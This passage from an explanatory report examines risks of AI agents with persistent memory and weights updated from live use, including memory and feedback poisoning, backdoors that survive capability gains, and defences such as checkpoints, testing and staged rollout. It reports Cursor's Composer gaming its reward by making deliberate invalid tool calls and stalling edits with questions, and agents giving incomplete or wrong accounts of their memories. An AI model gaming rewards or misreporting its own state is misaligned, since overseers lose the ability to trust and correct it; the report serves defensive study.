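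The controls also vary in what the model itself can do with memory. In the set-ups that Pulipaka and colleagues modelled on real products, Claude has commands to view, add, remove and replace memories, and a warning that stored memories may be malicious. Gemini has only a command to save them, because the researchers found no public record of the product's own memory tool.

Asking an agent to forget something is less reliable than deleting the entry by hand. *HEAMS* (2026) tested six memory systems with 100 requests to erase facts the agent demonstrably knew. The best system, MilaMem, erased 47% of the facts, and Letta erased 19%. The agents' accounts of their own memories were sometimes incomplete or wrong, so an auditor who asked the assistant what it remembered about payees could not trust the answer. *HEAMS* recommends interfaces that show users the stored entries themselves.

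### Agents whose weights change in use

Some products already update their weights from live use. Cursor, a company that makes programming software, did this first with Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, reported that Tab handled over 400 million requests a day and that releasing a version and collecting data for the next training step took 1.5 to 2 hours. In a simplified form of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and silence zero. If p is the chance of acceptance, a suggestion earns on average

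0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model learns to make a suggestion only when p is above 25%.

An attacker who accepts a bad suggestion turns a penalty of 0.25 into a reward of 0.75. This would normally have little effect among hundreds of millions of requests, but it might matter in a rare situation, such as code for an obscure library, where few honest users give feedback. A scarcity of honest examples also helps backdoor triggers work in ordinary training.

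Cursor later applied the method to Composer, a model that carries out longer coding tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor collected billions of tokens from live use, adjusted all the weights, ran a set of tests and released the result, as often as every five hours. The model found ways to cheat even though no one was attacking it. The training process originally discarded attempts that contained an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make one deliberately when it was likely to fail a task. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor was monitoring live use, noticed that Composer was making fewer edits, and changed the reward.

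Researchers are developing similar methods for other agents. *CLaaS* (2026) presents a service that stores an agent's live work in a replay buffer and trains the agent on it in the background. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains small assistants that run on a user's own machines. The method generates further attempts at each task and scores them against the single piece of live feedback, so one dishonest rating could affect several training examples.

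When an agent's weights change after release, developers have to screen the data before each update, because they can't later delete an example from the weights as they could delete a note from memory. They also need to keep old checkpoints and record which data went into each one. Rolling back to an earlier checkpoint is not enough if the poisoned examples remain in a replay buffer, because the agent will learn from them again in the next round of training.

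Testing every update is more practical when all users share one model. Suppose a safety test has 200 cases. Testing a new shared checkpoint every five hours would take about 6,700 runs a week, while testing 10,000 agents with private memories once a week would take two million. An assistant with private weights would be the hardest to supervise, because its owner couldn't read the updates and would find them expensive to test. It would be safer to keep its lessons as text, or to return its weights to a tested version at regular intervals.

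Better scores on coding or office work do not rule out a backdoor, since Boisvert's student models became much better at their tasks while they learned to leak data. Comparing each version only with the one before can also hide a slow decline. Dotson (2026), in *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models and updates to agentic AI*, reports that Microsoft's Foundry platform now lets companies apply reinforcement learning with their own data, and that each improvement becomes the next baseline. If a company accepted a 1% loss on a safety score at each update, 50 updates could remove almost 40% of the original score. Comparing every version with the first tested one would reveal this loss.

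Releasing an update to a few users first limits the damage if the update is bad. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, a guide to open-source software for training a coding service on live feedback, suggests starting with people who have opted in to experimental models. A small trial may still miss a backdoor if none of those users supplies the trigger.

Future agents may well change both their memory and their weights. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) compares the two kinds of change and suggests that reinforcement learning can improve how an agent uses its stored experience. The operator of such an agent would need to keep matching snapshots of its memory and weights. Restoring Sunday's memory would remove the Harbor Clearing rule, but if the assistant had trained on Tuesday's report, it could still favour the wrong payee because its weights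 had changed.
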